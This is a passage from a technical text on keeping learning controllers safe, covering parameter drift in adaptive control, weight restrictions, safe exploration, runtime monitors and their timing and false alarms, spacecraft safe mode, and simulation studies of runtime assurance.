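Let *Z* = *e* and *L* = 0. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that engineers use to show that a system settles. Here it is *V* = *e*²/2 + (*W* − *W*\*)²/(2*G*). The terms containing the weight cancel, which leaves

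d*V*/d*t* = −*ke*² + *eε*.

*V* falls whenever |*e*| is greater than |*ε*|/*k*, so a large error cannot last. When |*e*| is below that level, *V* can rise again, and the increase can come entirely from the weight.

### Rohrs' counterexample

The early proofs also assumed that the designer knew how many stages of lag separated the command from the response. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated a machine that broke this assumption. The designer's model was 2/(*s* + 1), a simple lag with a time constant of one second. (The symbol *s* is the standard shorthand for differentiation in control engineering.) The simulated machine was

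2/(*s* + 1) × 229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229).

The extra factor is a fast lag that hardly affects slow motions. Engineers call such effects unmodelled dynamics. Every real machine has them, for example in its actuators or in an arm that bends.

The controller sent the command *u* = *k*ᵣ*r* + *k*ᵧ*y*, where *r* is the reference input and *y* the measured output. It adjusted both parameters to make the machine respond like 3/(*s* + 3), three times as fast as the designer's model. At 16.1 radians per second, about 2.6 cycles per second, the controlled machine lagged by half a cycle, so corrections made the error larger. This is harmless if the feedback is weak. The size of *k*ᵧ started at 0.65, and according to the equations, the loop with fixed parameters is stable until that size reaches about 17.

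| Reference input | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1*t* | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8*t* | none | no instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1*t* | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8*t* | output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | constant 3.0 | output seems to settle, then becomes unstable |

In the last two runs the output looked steady for some time while *k*ᵧ drifted towards the point of instability, so monitoring the output alone would have given little warning. In the first run the loop became unstable while the parameters were still at values that would have been stable if held fixed. Checking each permitted value separately is therefore not enough, because changing the parameters can itself destabilise the loop.

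A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. According to Rohrs and colleagues, the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so halving the disturbance quadruples the time.

The example by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues shows that the proofs of the time did not cover ordinary machines, which always have some unmodelled dynamics and some disturbance. It does not show how often adaptive controllers fail in practice, because they chose the inputs to expose the problem and made the first one large so that the instability would appear within a reasonable simulation time. When they published the paper in a journal under the same title in 1985, the editor noted that it had already caused years of discussion, and the journal printed a commentary by Karl Åström after it.

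### Weight limits and projection

The most direct remedy is to keep the weight between −*M* and *M*. When the weight reaches a limit, the rule discards any update that would push it further out but still allows updates back towards the middle. In the drift example with *M* = 1, the weight stops growing after five seconds.

Projection is the general name for this method. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, use a smooth version with an inner limit *M*′ and an outer limit *M*. Between the two limits, the rule multiplies every outward update by

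(*M*² − *W*²)/(*M*² − *M*′²).

This factor falls from 1 at the inner limit to 0 at the outer one. With *M*′ = 0.8 and *M* = 1, a weight of 0.9 grows at about 0.11 per second instead of 0.2. The smooth transition makes the machine easier to analyse near the limit. A weight that starts within the outer limit never leaves it, whatever the machine does.

The designer has to know in advance which weights the machine might need. If the limit is too tight, the controller cannot correct a serious fault, and if it is too loose, the weights can drift far before the limit stops them.

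### Dead zones, leakage and error modification

A dead zone turns learning off when the error is small:

d*W*/d*t* = −*GZB* if |*Z*| > *z*₀, and 0 otherwise.

With *z*₀ = 0.15, the false signal of −0.1 has no effect and the weight stays at zero. The Lyapunov calculation shows that drift can occur only while |*e*| is below |*ε*|/*k*, so the designer sets the threshold *z*₀ to the largest possible |*ε*| divided by *k*. Emami and colleagues point out that the designer often does not know the bound on *ε*.

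Leakage, also called sigma-modification, constantly pulls the weight back towards zero:

d*W*/d*t* = −*G*(*ZB* + *σW*).

With *σ* = 0.05, the weight in the drift example settles at 0.1/0.05 = 2. The drawback is that the controller gradually loses what it has learned. Once it has corrected an error and *Z* is zero, the weight decays, and would halve in about seven seconds if the error did not return. In practice the error returns until it balances the leak, so the controller never fully corrects a permanent fault.

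Error modification, or e-modification, makes the leak proportional to the error. This is the *L*|*Z*|*W* term in the F-15 law. With *L* = 0.5, the drift example becomes d*W*/d*t* = 0.2 − 0.1*W*, and the weight again settles at 2. The leak stops when the error reaches zero, so the controller keeps what it has learned. But a constant bias, however small, drives the weight to *B*/*L*. A bias ten times smaller still takes the weight to 2, but ten times more slowly, whereas under leakage it would take the weight to 0.2.

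To compare the rules' drawbacks, suppose damage to the aircraft requires a correcting weight *W*\*, and *Z* = 0.1(*W* − *W*\*). This is the earlier error equation with *k* = 10 and no remainder, once the fast motion has settled. The table gives the weight after a minute of sensor bias and the weight each rule finally reaches after a real fault.

| Restriction | Sensor bias, nothing to learn | Fault needing *W* = 1.5 | Fault needing *W* = 3 |
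|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Weight limit of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dead zone of 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Leakage, *σ* = 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Error modification, *L* = 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

The dead zone ignores the sensor bias, but also ignores a real fault that produces an equally small signal. No rule based on *Z* alone can distinguish the two. Error modification fully corrects the moderate fault and then stops at 2, so it behaves like a weight limit of *B*/*L*. Engineers often combine several restrictions. On the F-15, Larson and colleagues could set *L*, a dead zone for each feedback signal, and upper and lower limits for the weights.

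Emami and colleagues measured how the restrictions affect tracking accuracy in a simulation of NASA's Generic Transport Model, a fixed-wing aircraft. With 20 neurons and no restriction, the mean error in pitch rate was 2.78 × 10⁻⁴. It rose to 4.61 × 10⁻⁴ with a dead zone, 4.45 × 10⁻⁴ with leakage and 3.31 × 10⁻⁴ with error modification, increases of about 66%, 60% and 19%. The unrestricted weights had settled in this case, so the restrictions brought no benefit. With 70 neurons the unrestricted weights drifted, and Emami and colleagues report that all three restrictions then prevented the drift and improved tracking. These results cover only one aircraft model and a few settings, but they agree with the table in that a restriction reduces accuracy when there is no drift to prevent.

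### Limiting the speed of learning and stopping it

A high learning rate makes the controller respond sharply to each error. Emami and colleagues warn that this can saturate the actuators and excite unmodelled dynamics. In their aircraft simulation, a high learning rate made the elevator oscillate at the start.

Digital controllers update at intervals, and for them a proof can give a maximum rate. Suppose that without a learning error the tracking error would shrink by a factor *c* at each step, with *c* between 0 and 1. For one weight with input *B* and no remainder, the Lyapunov function falls at every step if

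*GB*² < 1 − *c*²,

where *G* now applies to a whole step. With *c* = 0.7 and inputs no larger than 1, *G* must stay below 0.51. If the input can reach 2, the limit falls to about 0.13. (The printed derivation by Emami and colleagues omits a factor of two in one term and would allow a somewhat higher rate.) The condition is cautious. With a constant input, the loop actually remains stable up to *GB*² = 2(1 + *c*), or 3.4, but the stricter limit also covers inputs that change at every step.

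A lower learning rate slows drift but does not prevent it. If *G* is 1 instead of 2 in the drift example, the weight reaches 12 after two minutes instead of one. The controller also takes twice as long to correct a real fault, which may be too long for a damaged aircraft.

Stopping rules turn learning off under stated conditions, such as a sensor fault, an actuator at its limit or a weight that changes too fast. The F-15 programme used a stop-learning signal of this kind. In the drift example, if a monitor detects the bias after three seconds, the weight freezes at 0.6, so the designer has to decide whether to keep that value, restore an older one or remove the network's correction. Removing the correction suddenly can jolt the machine.

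Learning should also stop when a safety filter changes the controller's command, or else account for the difference between the two commands. If the learned controller orders acceleration and the filter brakes, the resulting error comes from the filter. An ordinary update rule would still adjust the weight to remove that error, and the adjustment would grow the longer the filter intervened.

### Adapting only the last layer

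The formulas above work as simply as they do because the network's output is linear in its weights. In a deep network, this holds only for the weights of the last layer. Designers therefore often fix the earlier layers, which turn the measurements into a list of features *B*(*x*), and let only the last layer learn. The correction is then *W*ᵀ*B*(*x*), which is linear in *W* even though it may be a complicated function of the state *x*.

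If the earlier layers learn too, the proof has to use a linear approximation of their effect around the current parameters, which adds another error that the designer must bound. Emami and colleagues tested a 15-neuron network on a simulated satellite, with and without adaptation in the hidden layer. Letting the hidden layer adapt reduced the error in the satellite's angles by about 40%. The effect on the network's estimate of the unknown forces is unclear, because they report a 35% improvement in the text, but the error in their tables rises from 0.0026 to 0.0039. When they varied the learning rates, the output weights mattered far more than the hidden layer, which they give as the reason most research adapts only the output weights.

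However, a controller restricted in this way can only combine features it already has. If ice changes an aircraft's behaviour in a way that no combination of the fixed features can represent, the remainder *ε* becomes large. A dead zone set for a smaller remainder may then allow drift again.

### Bounded weights and safe behaviour

A machine can crash even when a learning restriction keeps every weight within its limits. Suppose the robot from the last section learns how hard its brakes work, and a limit keeps its estimate within 20% of the true value of 5 m/s². If the estimate drifts to 6 m/s², the controller calculates that it can stop from 10 m/s in 8.3 metres, but it needs 10 metres. If it starts braking 8.3 metres from the wall, the robot hits the wall at about 4 m/s.

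Hussain and colleagues prove a lemma that projection bounds the parameter, with no assumption about the machine. Their theorem that the machine's motion is also bounded needs further assumptions, in particular that the loop is stable with the parameter held at its limit, for every machine the designer considers possible. In Rohrs' example, projection with a limit of 20 would hold the feedback gain at 20, above the critical value of 17, so the machine would still become unstable. A limit of 10 would keep the loop stable. Hussain and colleagues confirm that some limit satisfies their stability conditions for Rohrs' machine, although their controller adapts one parameter and the original adapted two.

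Even bounded motion may not be safe, because the bound can be larger than the distance to a wall. Hsu and colleagues note that neither stability nor safety implies the other. A Lyapunov proof bounded the F-15 network's weights and the tracking error, but Larson and colleagues simulated a fault in which the network sent a sudden, sustained pitch-up command. A monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. The proof did not cover such a fault, and the remedy was a better output constraint.

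A planner can allow for a controller's errors during learning if it knows how large the tracking error can become. *Adaptive Robust Control Contraction Metrics* (2023) derives a worst-case bound on this error from the known ranges of the unknown parameters and the fastest permitted adaptation. The planner can use the bound as a safety margin from the start. If the error can reach half a metre, the planner keeps the intended path at least half a metre further from every obstacle. Learning then improves accuracy within that margin. In the paper's simulated example, a controller that did not adapt also stayed within its bound, but its error never converged to zero.

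Recent theory extends stability proofs to more kinds of machines. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) covers nonlinear systems with random noise and allows an unmodelled part no larger than

*δ*(1 + |*Y*| + |*U*|),

where *Y* and *U* are recent measurements and commands. The system remains stable if *δ* is below a threshold that depends on the model and the noise. The error of a neural network can count as the unmodelled part. Somebody still has to show that this error stays within the bound, including in states the machine has not yet visited. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (2026) gives a result in the opposite direction. For one class of systems, it constructs a fixed parameter and a sequence of disturbances for which the adaptively controlled state escapes. Restricting the updates cannot be expected to rescue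 every machine.

### Exploring only where a model predicts safety

Adaptive controllers mostly learn from whatever errors occur. Other learning methods try out new behaviour on purpose, which can be dangerous before the controller knows the result. Safe exploration allows a trial only if a model predicts that it will be safe, with a margin for the model's uncertainty. A common choice is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each untested setting *x* a predicted value *m*(*x*) and a standard deviation *s*(*x*). The rule permits a trial if

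*m*(*x*) − *βs*(*x*) ≥ *h*₀,

where *h*₀ is the required safety margin and *β* sets the degree of caution.

Suppose the robot is learning how late it can brake from 10 m/s. Braking 12 metres from the wall has left 2 metres to spare. For braking at 11 metres, the model predicts a margin of 1.0 metre with a standard deviation of 0.3, so with *β* = 2 the cautious estimate is 0.4 metres. For 10.5 metres, it predicts a margin of 0.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the cautious estimate is −0.3. If *h*₀ is zero, the robot may try 11 metres but not 10.5. After a successful trial at 11 metres, the standard deviation at 10.5 might fall to 0.1, which would raise the cautious estimate to 0.3 metres and allow the robot to try 10.5 too.

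*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, describes a 2016 experiment in which Berkenkamp and colleagues used this approach to tune a quadrotor drone's controller. The survey also describes methods that check whether a robot can get back from a state before it explores that state. For example, a robot might drive safely down a ramp that it cannot climb again.

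The predictions depend on an assumption about how smoothly safety varies between tested settings, and on the machine staying the same. If the brakes wear, the earlier successes at 12 and 11 metres become misleading. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the permitted region may then have to shrink, and that exploration must pause if no available trial has adequate support.

Many reinforcement-learning methods, which learn from rewards, use a weaker restriction that limits the expected penalty for unsafe events. Zhou and colleagues point out that such a limit can still permit individual violations.

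Work from 2025 and 2026 also examines whether robots stay safe as they adapt to successive sets of conditions. Josifovski and colleagues (2025), whose work Zhou and colleagues review, penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most in earlier training. This resembles leakage, but it pulls the parameters towards their old values instead of zero. In robot experiments, the method reduced forgetting and kept average safety costs under control in the conditions tested. But a robot can remember how to carry a parcel and forget to slow down near people. In simulated tests by Coursey and colleagues (2026), less forgetting did not reliably preserve safety, and stronger penalties for unsafe behaviour sometimes reduced success at the task.

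### Rechecking proofs after an update

Even where regulators do not allow controllers to learn during operation, manufacturers update them between periods of operation. How an update affects an earlier proof depends on what it changes.

If only the learned controller changes, the proof for a Simplex filter still holds, but a filter such as gatekeeper needs the new version in its simulation. The monitor may also need recalibration. Zhou and colleagues explain that an updated controller can visit different states and produce different internal signals, so a failure detector calibrated on the old version may no longer have the same error rates. They warn against raising the alarm threshold just to reduce interventions, because this can hide a decline in safety.

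A new backup controller changes the recoverable set. If engineers make the robot's backup brake at 4 m/s² instead of 5 to protect its parcels, the robot is no longer recoverable when it is 12 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s. Engineers have to recalculate the set, and should install the new backup only when the machine is inside the recalculated set.

If the filter itself uses a learned model, every update to the model can change which commands the filter accepts. Fulton and Platzer (2019) developed a method that revises models and control logic together with their proofs, then rejects models that conflict with the machine's observations. Its safety result holds only if one of the candidate models is accurate. Most of the results Zhou and colleagues found were for single components, like this one. They found limited evidence about safety over a series of updates that also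 change the learning procedure.

Where proof is impossible, the maker can test each update statistically, but the chance of passing an unsafe update grows with the number of updates tested. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe update, and the maker tests 20 unsafe updates independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Keeping that total below 5% would require lowering the chance for each test to 0.25%. Showing that an update's failure rate is below 1% would then take about 600 failure-free trials instead of about 300.

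## Analysis of anomaly detection and the move to a safe state

Output constraints and learning restrictions depend on assumptions about the machine and its sensors, and safing protects the machine when those assumptions fail. The designer has to choose when a monitor trips and what the machine does next, and the two choices depend on each other. If the machine is slow to reach the safe state, the monitor has to trip early. Earlier trips are more often false alarms, which are tolerable only if the safe state does little harm.

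### What monitors can and cannot detect

The simplest monitor compares a measured speed, temperature or load with a limit. It works even when nobody foresaw the cause of the problem. But it may trip too late, as the 6 g monitor did in the F-15 simulation. It also misses dangers that do not change the measured quantity, such as a crack in a wheel.

A monitor can also compare redundant channels. If two rangefinders differ by a metre, at least one is wrong, but the monitor cannot identify which. With three, it can discard the one that disagrees with the other two. This comparison misses any error that all the channels share. For example, all three rangefinders may miss a glass wall because their beams pass through it.

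Monitors for unfamiliar inputs measure how far a camera image, or the network's internal representation of it, is from the training data. A large distance shows that the robot is in new surroundings, but doesn't show whether its controller will fail there. Such a monitor can trigger on a harmless new carpet and may miss a wet floor in a familiar corridor.

Other monitors estimate the controller's uncertainty by measuring how much several answers to the same input differ. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on simulated robot arms, including one that draws eight possible actions at each checkpoint. Agreement does not prove that the answers are right, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* of this common-mode failure in systems that use shared data and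 representations both to predict events and to choose or score actions.

If the controller learns during operation, a monitor can track its errors, its weights and the size of each update. This can reveal parameter drift that does not yet show in the output, as in the example by Rohrs and colleagues. But a large change in a weight may also be a correct adaptation, for example to worn brakes.

A heartbeat monitor detects when a program stops, but not when it keeps producing nonsense on schedule.

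*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes that monitors also check whether a component's stated assumptions, such as those about sensor quality or response time, still hold, and whether the machine is close to conditions in which it failed during testing. However, a monitor can check only what the software exposes to it. Some properties depend on hidden physical states or future events, and others take too long to compute. The paper also stresses that a threshold calibrated in tests is not a guarantee.

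Accuracy figures for monitors can also be misleading. All 262 failures recorded by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ended at a time limit of 220 steps, so counting steps was enough to separate failures from successes perfectly. One monitor tracked how long the arm had gone without moving more than a centimetre between checkpoints. It scored 0.979 over whole attempts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but 0.637 when given only an early part of each attempt.

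### The time budget

Detection, decision, switching and recovery must all finish before harm occurs. If a tank is filling towards its bursting pressure, the designer can add up the four times and compare the total with the time left. For a moving robot it is easier to add distances, because braking also delays the collision:

*d* ≥ *v*(*t*_detect + *t*_decide + *t*_switch) + *v*²/(2*a*).

The table applies this to the robot from the earlier sections, which travels at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Its monitor checks ten times a second and needs three alarms in a row. The times for the decision and the switch are assumptions.

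| Stage | Longest time (s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next check | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Two confirming checks | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Computing the decision | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Switching, until the brakes act fully | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Braking to a stop | 2.00 | 10.0 |
| Total | 2.43 | 14.3 |

A robot 12 metres from the wall could stop if it braked at once, but with these delays it will crash. If the faulty controller accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delays, the robot needs 16.3 metres to stop.

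The budget has to use the longest delays, which can be far longer than the average. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a supervisor that switches among several backup controllers. Its computation took 0.0281 milliseconds on average but 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case observed, about 147 times as long. Both fit easily into that system's control period of 50 milliseconds. In *VLA-Corrector* (2026), a monitor for a real robot arm that takes ten actions a second finished within 27.57 milliseconds in 95% of cases, and none of 500 measured steps missed its deadline. If the steps are independent, this result only shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.6% of steps are late, which would still allow up to about 216 late steps an hour.

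Estimating the state can add a delay. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, points out that an estimator working from a window of measurements may reconstruct the state as it was at the start of the window. With five measurements a tenth of a second apart, the estimate is 0.4 seconds old, and the robot has moved 4 metres since. In one of Al-Eryani's simulations, a monitor kept the system safe when it projected its estimate forward to the present, but not when it skipped the projection.

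A safety guarantee can also expire while software is computing its replacement. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) gives a rule for this case. If renewal takes at most *R* seconds and the machine checks every Δ*t* seconds, renewal should start while more than *R* + Δ*t* seconds of guaranteed safety remain. This leaves at least Δ*t* seconds when the new guarantee arrives. The paper's theorem assumes that the machine can switch to its fallback instantly, so a designer has to add the real switching time to *R* + Δ*t*.

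The time available to respond to a fault differs greatly between machines. According to *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, a mistaken command for full deflection of a control surface could break up the Shuttle if it lasted as little as 10 to 400 milliseconds. Ten checks a second would be too slow for the shorter of these times, even if the system acted on the first alarm without confirming it. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* uses an example from Cassini, which the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built for NASA, to explain why spacecraft need automatic responses. Cassini's signals took well over an hour to reach Earth from Saturn, so if a valve had failed to close, the pressure in the fuel tanks could have risen to a catastrophic level before the first warning arrived.

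How late an alarm can come also depends on the response. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulation's state at regular checkpoints during each attempt. They restored each checkpoint many times and either let the controller continue or first ran a fixed recovery manoeuvre, in which the arm paused, released its object if necessary and withdrew. They called a checkpoint recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%. For one controller, only 14 of 66 failed attempts had a checkpoint that was recoverable by continuing. When the manoeuvre was also an option, 34 had a recoverable checkpoint. But for a deliberately weakened version of the controller, the manoeuvre was worse than continuing. Of 87 attempts, 41 were recoverable with the manoeuvre and 51 by continuing.

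When the only option was to continue, every monitor tested gave its alarm after the last recoverable checkpoint in more than half of the cases that had both an alarm and such a checkpoint. This does not prove that the monitors were badly timed, because the last recoverable checkpoint often came so early that, for one of the two types of controller, an alarm at a random moment would also have been too late about 73% of the time.

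### False alarms

A monitor that makes ten checks a second makes 36,000 an hour. If each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the machine goes into its safe state needlessly about 3.6 times an hour. If a real emergency occurs once in 1,000 hours, there are 3,600 false trips for every real emergency.

Engineers can reduce false trips by requiring several alarms in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of three consecutive false alarms is (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹², or one false trip in about 28 million hours. The two extra checks take 0.2 seconds, during which the robot travels 2 metres at 10 m/s. If the robot is 12 metres from the wall and needs 10 metres to stop, this delay uses up its whole margin.

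The delay is longer if the monitor does not detect the real fault at every check. With a detection chance of *q* per check, the average number of checks needed for three alarms in a row is

(1 − *q*³) / ((1 − *q*)*q*³).

For *q* = 0.9 this is 3.7 checks, but for *q* = 0.5 it is 14, compared with 2 for a single alarm. The extra 12 checks add 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres of travel.

The figure of one false trip in 28 million hours is wrong if errors are correlated. Low sun can dazzle a camera for several seconds, and every check in that time will have the same error. Suppose each false alarm has an even chance of being followed by another, while the overall rate stays at 1 in 10,000. The 3.6 false alarms an hour then come in about 1.8 bursts, and a quarter of the bursts last for three checks or more. The machine therefore trips 0.45 times an hour, over 12 million times as often as it would if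 errors were independent. Waiting until the sun has moved would help, but it would use up the time budget. A second sensor that works in a different way is usually better.

Spacecraft engineers use both remedies. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Fault Protection* (1995) recommends filtering alarms. It also requires independent detections to agree at the same moment if a faulty sensor could trigger a severe response, such as an irreversible hardware change.

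A monitor's false-alarm rate may also change from one dataset to another. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set their monitors to wrongly stop 5% of successful attempts. On new attempts, the false-alarm rate was about 7% for the monitor that detected lack of movement and 26.5% for one that used the controller's internal signals.

They also calculated how many false alarms are affordable if every alarm stops the arm and restarts the task. They counted a reset as one unit of cost and a typical successful attempt as 0.1. An attempt that runs until the time limit then costs about 0.23 units, so even an immediate alarm cannot save more than that. A false alarm costs about 1.24 units, because it leads to a reset and a new attempt. In one test condition there were about 0.16 failures for every success, so a perfect detector broke even if it wrongly stopped

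0.16 × 0.23 / 1.24 ≈ 3%

of the successful attempts. Over the two main conditions, the limit ranged from 2.0% to 3.3%. The real monitor that looked for lack of movement detected 88% of failures in the first condition, but so late that it could afford only 1.0%. None of the monitors clearly lowered the cost in the main conditions.

These results are more about wasted time than safety, because every failure was a timeout and the simulation included no damage. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, which an immediate alarm would prevent, the same formula would allow false alarms in about 14% of successful attempts. A monitor that raises too many false alarms for a robot arm stacking blocks could therefore be worthwhile on a machine that can injure someone.

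### Choosing a safe state

The machine must be able to reach its safe state from any state in which the monitor may trip, and stay there until help arrives without relying on parts that may have failed. JPL adds that entering a fault response by mistake must not endanger the spacecraft.

| Safe state | Example | What can make it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Delivery robot on a pavement | Stopping on a railway crossing |
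| Loitering | Aircraft circling over clear ground | Lack of fuel, other aircraft |
| Holding attitude | Spacecraft facing the Sun | Lack of propellant, power or warmth |
| Degraded operation | Robot limited to walking speed | A fault that also affects slow driving |
| Handing over to a person | Aircraft with a pilot | Too little time to understand the problem |

Slowing a machine down in degraded operation can make it safer because it leaves more time to respond to a fault. At 2 m/s, the robot in the table above would travel about 1.3 metres from fault to standstill, instead of 14.3.

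Handing over to a person takes up much of the available time. If a remote operator needs five seconds to take over, a robot at 10 m/s travels 50 metres in the meantime. The designer therefore needs another safe state, such as slowing down, for those seconds and in case nobody responds.

Engineers call a design fail-safe if it relies on the machine being able to shut down, as a delivery robot usually can. An aircraft in flight has to keep working, as does a humanoid robot that needs power to stay upright, so both need a fail-operational design, in which enough equipment survives a fault for the machine to continue. *Space Shuttle Avionics System* explains that the Shuttle's unpowered runway landing demanded too much precision for degraded backup systems. Runtime assurance relies on a less capable backup, so it is harder to apply where only full performance is safe.

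The same machine can belong to both groups at different times. A spacecraft can normally switch off its instruments and wait. But if it stops its engine while entering orbit around a planet, it may fly past and lose the mission. During such critical events, JPL therefore puts completing the event ahead of the spacecraft's safety. Engineers may also disable some monitors or responses so that a false alarm doesn't interrupt the event.

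### Spacecraft safe mode step by step

JPL's guidance allows automatic responses only if operators on Earth cannot reasonably respond themselves or if the fault needs action within two weeks. Safe mode is the general response. On JPL spacecraft it typically works as follows:

1. A monitor compares a measurement with a threshold and counts consecutive violations. Morgan calls this counter a persistence filter. It screens out brief disturbances and can also give another monitor time to detect the fault first.
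2. If the violations persist, the monitor requests a response from the fault-protection software. Where possible, this software tries milder actions before more severe ones.
3. The computer cancels the stored sequence of commands, unless the sequence belongs to a critical event.
4. It switches off the instruments and other non-essential equipment.
5. It turns the spacecraft to an attitude that keeps temperatures within safe limits.
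6. It switches to a low-gain antenna, whose broad beam does not need precise pointing, and sets up simple radio links in both directions.
7. It reports the spacecraft's condition and waits for operators to find the cause.

If these aims conflict, JPL protects the hardware first, then the ability to receive commands, then the ability to send data. The spacecraft should be able to hold the safe state for at least two weeks.

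Safe mode cannot depend entirely on the main computer, because the computer may be part of the problem. Morgan describes what happens if one of Cassini's three power generators shorts out. The power system isolates all three generators, switches off non-essential equipment, restores the voltage and turns the essential equipment back on. When the main computer is working again, it reads the warnings the power system stored, reconnects the healthy generators and starts safe mode. NASA's *Onboard Systems* adds that spacecraft usually keep a minimal set of safing instructions in permanent memory, where neither a runaway program nor a power failure can erase them. On the Magellan spacecraft, these instructions took up one kilobyte.

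The command-loss timer covers a fault that operators cannot correct from Earth because the spacecraft no longer receives their commands. Each command that arrives resets the timer, for example to a week, so it works like a heartbeat monitor with a very long interval. If the timer reaches zero, the software responds as if the receiving equipment had failed, although a broken antenna on Earth could also have let the timer run out.

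On Cassini, the timer usually allowed several days. When it ran out, the spacecraft entered safe mode and waited 15 hours for a command. If none arrived, it began switching to spare radio units, waiting five to seven hours after each group of changes so that operators could try the new configuration. Finally, it switched to its second main computer, and the procedure could then repeat until a command arrived.

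These methods do not fully apply to learned controllers. JPL designs fault protection on the assumption that only one fault occurs at a time, so the software treats further alarms during a response as symptoms of the same fault. JPL also does not generally require protection against design errors, and a bad command from a network running on healthy hardware is closer to a design error than to a broken part.

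### Leaving the safe state

A machine that resumes work as soon as the alarm stops may switch repeatedly between normal operation and the safe state. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which makes the condition for leaving the safe state stricter than the condition for entering it. For example, a robot could slow to walking pace when its possible position error exceeds 0.5 metres, and return to full speed only after that error has stayed below 0.2 metres for ten seconds. The software can also limit the number of automatic returns. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* uses a similar rule when one guarantee replaces another. The new guarantee must begin with a margin above a set threshold, so that it does not expire by the next check.

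An alarm can stop even though the fault remains. A monitor may detect that a rangefinder is stuck because its reading stays constant while the wheels turn. Once the robot has stopped, a working rangefinder would also give a constant reading, so the alarm clears. The robot therefore needs a separate test before it resumes, such as rolling forward slowly in a clear space and checking that the reading changes.

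On spacecraft, operators are mostly responsible for restoring normal operation. JPL's rules forbid the software from restarting a non-critical sequence that it has cancelled, but a critical sequence may resume by itself after the response. A response can also relax the monitors' thresholds, because the new configuration may have unusual temperatures or voltages that would otherwise trip the monitors again.

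JPL designs fault responses, other than the one for command loss, to disable themselves after their last action so that a false alarm doesn't cause an endless loop. However, if the same fault recurs before someone re-enables the response, the spacecraft may have no automatic way to handle it.

### When the monitor's own sensors fail

A monitor that uses the same sensors as the controller can fail at the same time. If a shared camera misses an obstacle, the controller drives towards it and the monitor calculates that the path is clear. Separate sensors help only to the extent that they fail independently. Suppose each of two rangefinders has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 100 million. If 5% of failures come from a common cause that disables both, such as dust or loss of a shared power supply,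 the chance is about 1 in 200,000, or 500 times higher.

Al-Eryani's main result concerns a monitor that receives up to *q* false measurements, which may have any value, when nobody knows which ones are false. For a linear model without noise, Al-Eryani proves that the monitor can guarantee safety without interrupting the controller needlessly if and only if the measurements left after removing any 2*q* of them still determine the quantity that matters for safety. The proof that this condition is necessary assumes that the untrusted controller can push the machine into the danger that the false measurements hide.

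An example with rangefinders shows why the number is 2*q*. Assume at most one rangefinder is wrong, so *q* = 1. If there are two and one reads 2 metres while the other reads 12, either distance could be correct, and no calculation can determine which. Removing two measurements leaves none. With three rangefinders, at least two will agree on the true distance, and removing any two still leaves one that measures it.

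If the measurements fail the test, the monitor has to give up some safety or some availability. It can stay safe by switching to the backup whenever any state consistent with the measurements is dangerous. The robot with two rangefinders would then brake whenever either gave a short reading, so one faulty sensor could keep it standing still. Noise causes more needless interruptions because it makes more states consistent with the same measurements. The problem disappears if trusted measurements alone determine the safety-relevant quantity, because the monitor can then ignore the other measurements, no matter how many are false.

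The result is a single author's theory, supported by simulations of load control in a mobile phone network. It has not yet been tried on a vehicle or robot, and it needs an accurate model of the system. The theory allows false measurements to take any value, so it should protect against accidental faults as well as attacks. The impossibility result is less worrying for accidental faults in larger systems, where the false values must match each other closely to hide a danger. In Al-Eryani's simulations, even a deliberate attacker whose model of the network was wrong by 1% was detectable in 92% of trials.

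## Simulation experiments with learned controllers

In simulation, researchers can train hundreds of controllers that differ in only one respect, then run each from the same starting points with and without a safeguard.

### Training with a filter and then removing it

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so researchers often put a safety filter in the training loop to prevent crashes. The controller may then never learn to avoid danger itself. If the delivery robot earns rewards for speed and the filter always brakes in time, it gets no penalty for driving toward the wall.

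Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers to find out how often this happens. They used ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, filter and reward, because earlier comparisons were unreliable. They had repeated published studies with the original code and found that in some, the "safe" methods had easier starting conditions or more careful tuning. Once they removed these advantages, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

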